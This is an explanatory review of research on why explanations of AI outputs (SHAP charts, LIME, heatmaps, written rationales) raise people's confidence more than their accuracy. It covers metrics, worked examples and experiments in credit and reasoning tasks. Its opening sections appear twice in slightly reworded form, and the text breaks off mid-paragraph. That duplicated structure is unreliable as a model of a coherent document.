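# Why explanations of AI outputs make people overconfident

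## What is explanation-induced overconfidence, and what would show its cause?

Explanation-induced overconfidence occurs when people who see an explanation of an AI system's output become more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate. An explanation is information shown with the output and presented as the reason the system gave it or the reason it is correct. Engineers add explanations so that people can check the system's work, and sometimes people do. Researchers who have instead observed overconfidence have proposed several causes: an illusion of understanding, the fluency of the text, confirmation bias, anchoring, a habit of treating the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and shallow reading.

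Suppose a loan officer is reviewing a credit application. A model predicts a 31% chance that the applicant will default, compared with an average of 12% for all applicants. A bar chart below the prediction shows how each factor contributed to it. The chart was made with SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Financial institutions commonly use SHAP on opaque credit-risk models, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). Past debt collections add 11 percentage points, heavy use of existing credit adds 9, and a good income subtracts 1, which together account for the full difference between 12% and 31%. The officer was leaning towards refusing the application before seeing the chart and now feels sure about refusing it.

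The officer has learned how much each factor contributed to the model's estimate, but not whether 31% is a good estimate for this applicant. The bars would add up even if it were a bad one.

People also draw conclusions from such charts that the charts cannot support. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine laypeople about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. The interviewees generally read the SHAP chart correctly, ranking the features and identifying which ones had lowered the score. But four of them also inferred from the bars how the score would move if a feature changed. One reasoned that the features with negative bars must have low values and needed raising. However, a SHAP chart shows only how much a feature's current value contributed to the score, and raising that value could move the score either way.

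### How the explanations are made

The officer's chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. SHAP calculates the number for past debt collections by comparing the model's predictions with that feature known and unknown, across combinations of the other features, and averaging the differences. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other applicants. Some of the resulting applicants could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, but the model's predictions for them still affect the chart. LIME, the other widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's predictions for them and fits a weighted sum to the results. If the sum fits badly, its weights are a poor guide to the model. An explanation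 is faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible, and both methods can produce unfaithful explanations.

A heatmap is a feature attribution drawn over an image or a text, with colour on the parts said to have mattered most. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) showed people heatmaps for visual puzzles. They used occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and colours it by how much the prediction changes. If two parts of the image carry the same information, covering either one changes the prediction little, so both look unimportant even though the model depends on them.

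Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, used a classifier that labels a restaurant review positive or negative by adding up a score for each word, so a heatmap of the word scores shows the actual numbers the model adds. They chose this very simple system because, with an opaque model, they could not have told whether people were reacting to the system or to the shortcomings of its explanations.

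Natural-language explanations are written rationales, usually from a language model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) collected chains of thought by telling the model to reason step by step before answering, and post-hoc explanations by asking it to justify an answer it had already given. Neither procedure ensures that the text matches the computation that produced the answer, and they cite earlier work in which researchers could manipulate rationales without affecting the model's predictions. Rationales also tend to be arguments that the answer is right. For example, "Recent debt collections make default likely" describes the applicant, but a loan officer could easily mistake it for a description of how the model reached its answer.

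### Three kinds of confidence, and overreliance

The officer may have become more confident in the decision itself, for example 90% certain that refusing is right. To check whether that confidence is justified, we need to know how often such decisions turn out to be correct.

Or the officer may feel surer that they understand the model, including how it weighs debt collections against income. We can check this by having the officer predict what the model will do with new applications. Schuff and colleagues did this with 200 online workers, who predicted the review classifier's output and rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Heatmaps made the classifier feel more predictable than bar charts did, but the format of the explanation had no significant effect on how many predictions people got right. An older survey of 97 user studies, *Towards Human-centered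 Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), similarly reports that explanations improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding.

Finally, the officer may have more confidence in the model, believing it is usually right. Researchers mostly call this trust, and its benchmark is the model's accuracy. People can trust a model without understanding it. In Schuff and colleagues' data, those who trusted the classifier more were worse at predicting its outputs.

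Unlike all of these, overreliance is something people do: they follow AI advice when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, insist on this distinction and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An officer with forty files to clear may accept a doubtful refusal without feeling sure it is right. A colleague may overrule a correct prediction with complete certainty, and so be overconfident without overrelying on the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when they should, and argue that trust ratings cannot show this.

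The literature uses terms loosely enough to mislead readers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports rates of "false trust", but these are the rates at which people accepted incorrect answers, which is overreliance. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately when someone encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. That improvement doesn't show that their confidence changed.

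### Putting numbers on it

Two subtractions do most of the work:

- overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct
- discrimination = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

Suppose, with invented figures, that the officer decides 100 applications using the model's predictions alone, then 100 comparable ones using predictions and explanations. For each decision, the officer states a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The model is wrong about 20 applications in each batch.

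| | Predictions alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70 | 71 |
| Mean confidence when right | 74% | 84% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 64% | 80% |
| Mean confidence overall | 71% | 82.8% |
| Overconfidence | 1 point | 11.8 points |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 4 points |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 74 | 75 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

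Overall confidence in the second column is 0.71 × 84 + 0.29 × 80 = 82.8, which is 11.8 points above the 71% of decisions that were correct. Accuracy changed by one decision and overreliance did not change, so an experimenter who recorded only agreement with the model would conclude that the explanations had no effect.

The two measures capture different kinds of harm. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates bias, a person's general level of confidence, from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. If the explanations had only raised the officer's confidence by 12 points on every decision, the officer would still have been less confident in the shaky decisions than in the sound ones, and could still have picked out the files worth a second look. With discrimination down to 4 points, the officer's confidence is little help in finding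 those files.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, is stricter than a zero on the overconfidence measure. Take someone who is 95% sure on half of the cases, 55% sure on the rest, and right 75% of the time on both. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero, yet the person is badly calibrated. A calibration score catches this by squaring the gap at each level of confidence and averaging over all judgments:

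C = (1/N) Σ nₜ(xₜ − cₜ)²

N is the number of judgments, nₜ is the number made at confidence level t, xₜ is the value of that level, and cₜ is the proportion of those nₜ judgments that were correct. This person scores 0.04, where 0 is perfect calibration.

Discrimination is also harder to compare when accuracy differs. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of this ability, including the simple difference in confidence. All were valid, but many depended strongly on how well people performed the task. The comparison in the table is fairly safe because accuracy barely changes. It would be much less safe for the law-school admission questions that Cohen and colleagues also used, where accuracy was 48.5% with predictions alone and 72.5% with a language model's explanations.

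Few experiments on AI explanations report figures that fit these formulas directly. Many record confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, and one cannot subtract a percentage of correct answers from a 3.8. Such a scale can show that confidence rose while accuracy stood still. It cannot show that people ended up overconfident, since they may have started out too doubtful. Another near miss is to split confidence by whether the AI was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives means of 5.86 out of 7 for correct advice and 5.70 for incorrect advice among people who saw no explanation. That gap is not discrimination, because a person who rejects incorrect advice may well be right. (Explanations made no significant difference to confidence in that experiment, so the effect does not appear everywhere.)

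### Four tests for a proposed cause

Showing that confidence rose more than accuracy is one job and showing why is another. Evidence for a particular mechanism should meet four tests:

1. The experimenters varied the proposed cause while the AI's advice stayed the same.
2. They measured the mental process in question and did not infer it afterwards from the results.
3. They recorded confidence as well as agreement with the AI.
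4. A rival mechanism predicted a different result.

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), an experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, shows how hard it is to meet all four. In it, 8,860 UK adults judged whether an algorithm had decided five credit applications correctly. A control group saw a description of the data available to the algorithm. Another group saw which features the algorithm used, how important each was and in which direction it pushed the decision. The control group judged 82% of the decisions correctly, and 72% of its members said they felt confident about challenging a wrong one. In the group that saw the features, accuracy was 3 percentage points lower and the share who felt confident was 6 points higher.

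Everyone saw the same applicants and the same decisions by the algorithm, so the advice was held constant, as the first test requires. The proposed cause is harder to isolate because the explanations differed in several ways at once, including how many inputs they listed. A cleaner comparison comes from two further groups, who saw the same material except that one also got the algorithm's explicit rule, of the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The rule reduced the share of people who caught a refusal based on a single feature from 71% to 59%, but the share who felt confident was about 76% in both groups. The rule therefore didn't impair people's judgment by making them feel surer, so the loss of accuracy and the gain in confidence may have separate causes.

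Matching accuracy also isn't enough to hold advice constant. When Cohen and colleagues compared kinds of support on the visual puzzles, the written explanations came with predictions from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the heatmaps came with predictions from a different system, DCNet. The researchers picked puzzles so that each group saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones, but the groups still got different advice, and one set of errors may have been harder to spot.

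Belton and colleagues suggest that people who could see the algorithm's logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it and stopped asking whether the logic was sound. That seems plausible, but nobody measured what the participants were checking, and the researchers say they did not design the experiment to identify mechanisms.

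## What is explanation-induced overconfidence, and what would show its cause?

Explanation-induced overconfidence occurs when seeing an explanation of an AI system's output makes people more confident without a matching increase in accuracy. An explanation is information shown with the output and presented as the reason the system gave it or the reason it is correct. Engineers add explanations so that people can check the system's work, and people sometimes use them that way. Researchers who have observed overconfidence instead have proposed several causes: an illusion of understanding, the fluency of the text, confirmation bias, anchoring, a habit of treating the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and shallow reading.

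Suppose a loan officer is reviewing a credit application. A model predicts a 31% chance that the applicant will default, compared with an average of 12% for all applicants. The officer also sees a bar chart made with SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. Financial institutions commonly use such methods on opaque credit-risk models, according to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026). One bar adds 11 points for past debt collections, another adds 9 for heavy use of existing credit, and a third subtracts 1 for a good income. Together, the bars account for the full difference between 12% and 31%. The officer was leaning towards refusal before seeing the chart and now feels sure.

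The officer has learned how the model's estimate breaks down into parts, but not whether 31% is a good estimate for this applicant. The bars would add up even if the estimate were bad.

People also draw conclusions from such charts that the charts cannot support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine laypeople about a neural network that scored requests for a higher credit-card limit. The interviewees generally read the SHAP chart correctly and could rank the features and see which ones had lowered the score. But four of them also inferred from the bars how the score would move if a feature changed. One reasoned that the features with negative bars must have low values and needed raising. The chart does not support that inference, because it shows the contribution of each feature's current value, and raising the value could move the score either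 way.

### How the explanations are made

The officer's chart is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. To get the number for past debt collections, SHAP compares the model's predictions with that feature known and unknown, across combinations of the other features, and averages the differences. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software typically fills the gap with values from other applicants. Some of the resulting applicants could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years of credit history, but the model's predictions for them still affect the bars in the chart. LIME, another widely used method, makes many altered copies of the application, records the model's predictions for them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. If the sum fits badly, its weights describe the model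 poorly. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed, whether or not it sounds plausible, and both methods can produce unfaithful explanations.

A heatmap is a feature attribution drawn over an image or a text, with colour on the parts said to have mattered most. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed people heatmaps for visual puzzles made by occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and colours it by how much the prediction changes. But if two parts of the image carry the same information, covering either one changes little, so both look unimportant even though the model depends on them.

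Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, avoided the problem by choosing a simple system. Their classifier labels a restaurant review positive or negative by adding up a score for each word, so a heatmap of the word scores shows the model's actual calculation. They point out that with an opaque model, it would have been hard to tell whether people were reacting to the system or to flaws in its explanations.

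Natural-language explanations are written rationales, usually from a language model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, collected two kinds: chains of thought, in which the model was told to reason step by step before answering, and post-hoc explanations, in which it was asked to justify an answer it had already given. Neither procedure ensures that the text matches the computation that produced the answer, and Hong and Roth cite earlier work in which researchers could manipulate rationales without affecting the model's predictions. A rationale also tends to be an argument that the answer is right. "Recent debt collections make default likely" is a statement about the applicant, but the officer could easily mistake it for one about the model.

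### Three kinds of confidence, and overreliance

The officer may have become more confident in the decision itself, for example 90% certain that refusing is right. To check whether that confidence is justified, we need to know how often such decisions turn out to be correct.

Or the officer may feel more confident that they understand the model, such as how it weighs debt collections against income. We can check this by having the officer predict what the model will do with new applications. Schuff and colleagues did this with 200 online workers, who predicted the review classifier's output and rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Heatmaps made the classifier feel more predictable than bar charts did, but the explanation's format had no significant effect on how many predictions the workers got right. In an older survey of 97 user studies, *Towards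 Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) similarly report that explanations improved people's sense of understanding but had mixed effects on their tested understanding.

The officer may also be more confident that the model is usually right. Researchers mostly call this trust, and the benchmark for it is the model's accuracy. People can trust a model without understanding it well. In Schuff and colleagues' data, the people who trusted the classifier more were worse at predicting its outputs.

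Overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong, differs from all of these because it is a behaviour. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also distinguish behaviour from feeling in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. An officer with forty files to clear, for example, may accept a doubtful refusal without feeling sure it is right. Overconfidence can also occur without overreliance, since a colleague may feel certain when overruling a correct prediction. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 papers on whether people follow AI advice only when they should, and argue that researchers cannot determine this by measuring trust.

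The literature uses terms loosely enough to mislead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports rates of "false trust", but these measure how often people accept incorrect answers, which is overreliance rather than overconfidence. Results about decisions also don't establish how confident people felt. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically, but they could have felt just as sure as before.

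### Putting numbers on it

Two subtractions do most of the work:

- overconfidence = mean confidence − proportion correct
- discrimination = mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications with the model's predictions alone, then 100 comparable ones with predictions and explanations. For each decision, the officer states a confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. The model is wrong about 20 applications in each batch. All the figures are invented.

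| | Predictions alone | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 70 | 71 |
| Mean confidence when right | 74% | 84% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 64% | 80% |
| Mean confidence overall | 71% | 82.8% |
| Overconfidence | 1 point | 11.8 points |
| Discrimination | 10 points | 4 points |
| Decisions that agree with the model | 74 | 75 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

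The overall confidence in the second column is 0.71 × 84 + 0.29 × 80 = 82.8, which is 11.8 points higher than the 71% of decisions that were correct. Accuracy changed by only one decision and overreliance did not change, so an experimenter who recorded only agreement with the model would conclude that the explanations had almost no effect.

The two measures capture different kinds of harm. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, separate bias, a person's general level of confidence, from sensitivity, the ability to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones. If the explanations had raised the officer's confidence by 12 points on every decision, the officer would still have felt less sure of the shaky decisions than of the sound ones, and could still have picked out the files worth a second look. With discrimination down to 4 points, much of that difference in confidence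 is gone.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, is stricter than a zero on the overconfidence measure. Take someone who is 95% sure on half of the cases, 55% sure on the rest, and right 75% of the time on both. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so overconfidence is zero, yet the person is badly calibrated. A calibration score catches this by squaring the gap at each level of confidence and averaging over all judgments:

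C = (1/N) Σ nₜ(xₜ − cₜ)²

N is the number of judgments, nₜ is the number made at confidence level t, xₜ is that confidence level, and cₜ is the proportion of those nₜ judgments that were correct. This person scores 0.04, where 0 is perfect calibration.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of discrimination, including the simple difference in confidence. All were valid, but many depended strongly on how well people performed the task. The comparison in the table is fairly safe because accuracy barely changes. It would be much less safe for the law-school admission questions that Cohen and colleagues also used, where accuracy was 48.5% with predictions alone and 72.5% with a language model's explanations.

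Experiments on AI explanations often report figures that do not fit these formulas. Where people rate their confidence from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, one cannot subtract a percentage of correct answers from a 3.8. Such a scale can show that confidence rose while accuracy stood still. It cannot show that people ended up overconfident, since they may have started out too doubtful. Another near miss is to split confidence by whether the AI was right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives means of 5.86 out of 7 for correct advice and 5.70 for incorrect advice among people who saw no explanation. That gap is not discrimination, because a person who rejects incorrect advice may well be right. (Explanations made no significant difference to confidence in that experiment, so the effect does not appear everywhere.)

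### Four tests for a proposed cause

Showing that confidence rose more than accuracy is one job and showing why is another. Evidence for a particular mechanism should meet four tests:

1. The experimenters varied the proposed cause while the AI's advice stayed the same.
2. They measured the mental process in question and did not infer it afterwards from the results.
3. They recorded confidence as well as agreement with the AI.
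4. A rival mechanism predicted a different result.

An experiment for the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, shows how hard it is to meet all four. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) had 8,860 UK adults judge whether an algorithm had decided five credit applications correctly. A control group saw a description of the data available to the algorithm. Another group saw which features the algorithm used, and the importance and direction of each one's effect. The control group judged 82% of the decisions correctly, and 72% of its members said they felt confident about challenging a wrong one. The group that saw the features was 3 percentage points less accurate, but the share who said they felt confident was 6 points higher.

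Everyone saw the same applicants and the same decisions by the algorithm, as the first test requires of the advice. The proposed cause is harder to isolate, because the explanations differed in several ways at once, including how many inputs they listed. Two further groups allow a cleaner comparison, because they saw the same material except that one also got the algorithm's explicit rule, of the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept". The share who caught a wrongful refusal based on a single feature was 71% without the rule and 59% with it, but about 76% felt confident in both groups. The rule made people's judgment worse with no sign of making them more confident, so the loss of accuracy and the gain in confidence may have separate causes.

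Matching accuracy is also not enough to hold advice constant. Cohen and colleagues compared kinds of support on the visual puzzles, pairing written explanations with predictions from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and heatmaps with predictions from a different system, DCNet. They picked puzzles so that each group saw six correct predictions and four wrong ones, but one system's errors may still have been harder to spot than the other's.

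Belton and colleagues suggest that people who could see the algorithm's logic checked whether it had followed that logic and stopped asking whether the logic was sound. That is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not design the experiment to identify mechanisms. Eye tracking can provide more direct evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), explanations drew people's gaze away from the shift plan they were deciding on. Neither their acceptance of the advice nor their confidence changed significantly, so a shift in attention may not affect confidence. Correlation is also weak evidence that a variable is a mediator, meaning that a cause produces its effect through it. If people who trust a system more also follow it more, a general liking for computers could cause both.

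Belton and colleagues did record confidence, but only as a single rating at the end, so discrimination can't be computed. Readers also need to check whether an experiment concerns the user's confidence or the AI's. In the loan-application experiment of *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people relied on the AI more when the AI's own confidence was high.

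The credit experiment has most trouble with the fourth test. Besides the idea that people merely checked the logic, Belton and colleagues propose that extra information makes errors harder to find because there is more to read. Adding the rule added both logic and text, so the drop from 71% to 59% fits both ideas. To separate them, one could give another group a passage of the same length about something irrelevant to the decision, such as how the lender stores its data. If that group missed just as many errors, the amount of reading would be the likelier cause.

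## Do explanations raise confidence more than accuracy?

Explanations sometimes raise confidence more than accuracy, but not reliably. In the Financial Conduct Authority's credit experiment, people who saw how the algorithm weighed its inputs were slightly less accurate at judging its decisions, yet more often felt confident. In some other experiments, confidence rose but accuracy did not change. In others, neither changed, or confidence fell to a more realistic level. Researchers have measured accuracy far more often than confidence, so the average effect on accuracy is easier to establish.

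### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 27 articles on explainable AI (XAI) in classification tasks. Across 7,706 participants, people who saw an AI's prediction with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who saw the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, that would be an improvement of a little over one percentage point. People with explained predictions outperformed people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction.

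Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear randomisation or participants dropped from the analysis. The effect was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments but only 0.05 in the low-risk ones, which is not distinguishable from zero. The effect did not differ significantly between types of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the prediction. Haag did not analyse natural-language explanations as a separate type.

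The near-zero average does not seem to result mainly from large benefits in some experiments offsetting large harms in others. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, the average barely changed and most of the disagreement between experiments disappeared. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a review of heatmap experiments, similarly found that people's performance depended heavily on the AI's accuracy and surprisingly little on features of the explanation.

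A newer meta-analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, read and code 420 papers on generative AI, and combined 1,955 results from them. People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. The gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

But this analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used stronger models or tasks that suited AI better. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. Haag's comparison is the better guide to what an explanation adds, because both groups had the AI's prediction.

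Neither meta-analysis covers confidence. For that we have to look at individual experiments, and there are not many that recorded it alongside accuracy.

### Confidence after a prediction, then an explanation

Cohen and colleagues ran one such experiment with 27 master's students in scientific and technical subjects. The students solved up to 16 visual puzzles of the kind found in intelligence tests, each requiring them to work out the missing panel of a pattern. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation of it. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The explanations were heatmaps in one block of puzzles and rationales written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the other. The students earned money for each correct answer.

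| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised the students' accuracy by almost 13 percentage points but did not make them more confident. Adding the explanation raised their confidence by 0.2 points (p = .010), with no gain in accuracy (p = .960).

The experiment can't show whether the explanation inflated their confidence, because it had no group that took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation. Everyone saw the explanation last, on their third look at the same puzzle, and people may grow surer of an answer simply because they have considered it again and decided to keep it.

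The students' confidence may also have been catching up with earlier gains in accuracy. Over the whole process, accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points and confidence by only 0.15 points on the five-point scale. The students had good reason to feel surer at the end than at the beginning but, judging by accuracy, they had no new reason to feel surer at the third stage than at the second.

Cohen and colleagues report confidence for heatmaps and rationales together, so either could have caused the rise. They also don't report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, which would have shown whether students' confidence became worse at distinguishing the two. They did compare the explanations' effects on accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. When it was wrong, students answered correctly 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their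 accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%. So there is no sign that the explanations led students to adopt the AI's mistakes, although 27 students are too few to rule it out.

A rise of 0.2 points is small, but confidence seems to affect whether people change their answers. When their first answer differed from the AI's, students who had rated their confidence at 1 switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for those who had rated it at 5. This is a correlation, and the students rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer. Still, if confidence gained from an explanation works the same way, it could make people harder to correct afterwards.

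The credit experiment was much larger and avoided the problem of the third look, because separate groups saw the different explanations. Confidence again rose without any gain in accuracy. Together, the two experiments are decent evidence that the effect exists.

Explanations can also raise trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that software engineers trusted a code-review system more when it gave full explanations tied to specific code changes than when it gave none. This added trust would be a problem only if the engineers also trusted the system more when it was wrong.

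### When explanations help people catch errors

Cohen and colleagues also found a case where explanations improved accuracy a great deal. They gave 80 students ten logical-reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the answers were right and four were wrong. Separate groups of 20 saw the answers alone, with an expert's explanations, with ChatGPT-5's probability for each option, or with ChatGPT-5's explanations.

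| | Answer alone | Expert explanation | Probabilities | ChatGPT-5 explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI was right | 62.5% | 68.3% | 55.0% | 89.2% |
| Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | 27.5% | 36.2% | 35.0% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 55.5% | 47.0% | 72.5% |

Cohen and colleagues call the second row recovery. Since the AI was right on 60% of the questions, overall accuracy is 0.6 × agreement + 0.4 × recovery. For the ChatGPT-5 explanations, that gives 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 72.5.

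If the explanations had only made people more compliant, agreement would have gone up and recovery would have gone down. Both went up. The students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations were also the only group to beat the AI's own 60%, although they still failed to correct more than half of its errors. (The paper prints the same test statistic for recovery and for accuracy, so one of them is probably a slip. The 24-point difference in accuracy is large in any case.)

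Cohen and colleagues got a different result when they ran a similar comparison on visual puzzles with 100 students. Students working alone got 24.6% right, while every group with AI support got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. Students who saw Claude's written explanations recovered from 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for students who saw probabilities. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = .055), and the two groups' predictions came from different systems.

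Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations helped with the LSAT and not with the puzzles because words suit a verbal problem, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the words back into shapes. They also point out that the models and the quality of the explanations differed between the two tasks.

The prompts may also have mattered. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options and showed students the output unedited. A student could therefore read something about the correct option even when the AI had chosen another. An argument for a single answer gives the reader much less to compare. The experiments did not vary the prompt alone, so this is a guess.

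Other evidence fits the idea that an explanation helps when it contains information the reader can use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text, but hardly helped them tell whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little information that people weren't already using.

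*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. But the agents wrote their own explanations, so those that cited clues may simply have been better agents. Players trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right.

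In both of these larger experiments, Cohen and colleagues asked about understanding, clarity and trust, but not confidence. They report the ratings only for groups that saw something besides the AI's answer, so there is no baseline. On the LSAT, the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations gave the highest ratings and had the highest accuracy. On the puzzles, the group with Claude's explanations rated its understanding at 4.10 out of 5 but corrected the fewest errors. A high rating is evidently a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped.

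### Earlier results on following wrong advice

Much of the concern about explanations comes from two 2021 papers. In one, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues had crowdworkers classify product reviews and answer LSAT questions with help from RoBERTa, a language model much weaker than today's. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, but people's answers were no more accurate than when they saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it.

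Cohen and colleagues took the expert explanations for their 2026 LSAT experiment from that earlier work. Students who saw them recovered from 36.2% of errors, compared with 27.5% for students who saw only the AI's answer. With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence of a benefit, but it does not show the harm found earlier. The AI and the participants were different, so the same kind of explanation may have had a different effect.

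Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) used a simpler model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, so they could hold its predictions constant. Across several experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw how much weight the model put on each input, and others saw only the inputs and the predicted price. Participants who saw the weights of a model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, possibly because they had too much to take in.

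This second result suggests that understanding a model is not a reliable safeguard, since people can know how it works and still overlook its mistake about a particular apartment. However, the main findings of both papers concern what people did with bad predictions, so they are evidence of overreliance, not of raised confidence.

### No change when people could open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations affect people's confidence and found no effect. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight factual claims each, with true-or-false verdicts from the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a control group saw a sentence restating the verdict and the model's certainty.

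Average confidence did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .652). It was 5.70 out of 7 with explanations of the verdict, 5.78 with explanations of the uncertainty and 5.78 in the control group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdicts. People who saw explanations of the verdict rated them as more useful than the control group rated its restatement. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis, reprints the paper, so the two publications count as one null result.

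Everyone in this experiment could click to read the two documents on which the AI had based its verdict. Warren and colleagues think this access made up for differences between the explanations, and the clicking data partly support them. In the control group, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People with explanations therefore felt as confident as the others after checking less of the evidence.

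That result is less comforting than "no effect". An explanation may have given people some of the confidence they would otherwise have got from reading the documents, in which case the two sources could have balanced out in the averages. The experiment could not test this because it did not include a group without access to the documents.

There are other reasons for caution. Warren and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one. The control group also saw a sentence where an explanation would go, along with the model's certainty. And participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, not whether a claim was true. They rated their confidence in that choice, so a high rating could mean they were sure that more research was needed.

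### When explanations lower confidence

In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made professionals less overconfident. In their first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to predict the listing prices of four apartments or delegate the predictions to a model. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10% of the listing price. At the start, some agents saw SHAP plots of how the model's estimates generally changed with features such as living space, plus a breakdown of three example predictions. The rest saw the same examples without explanations.

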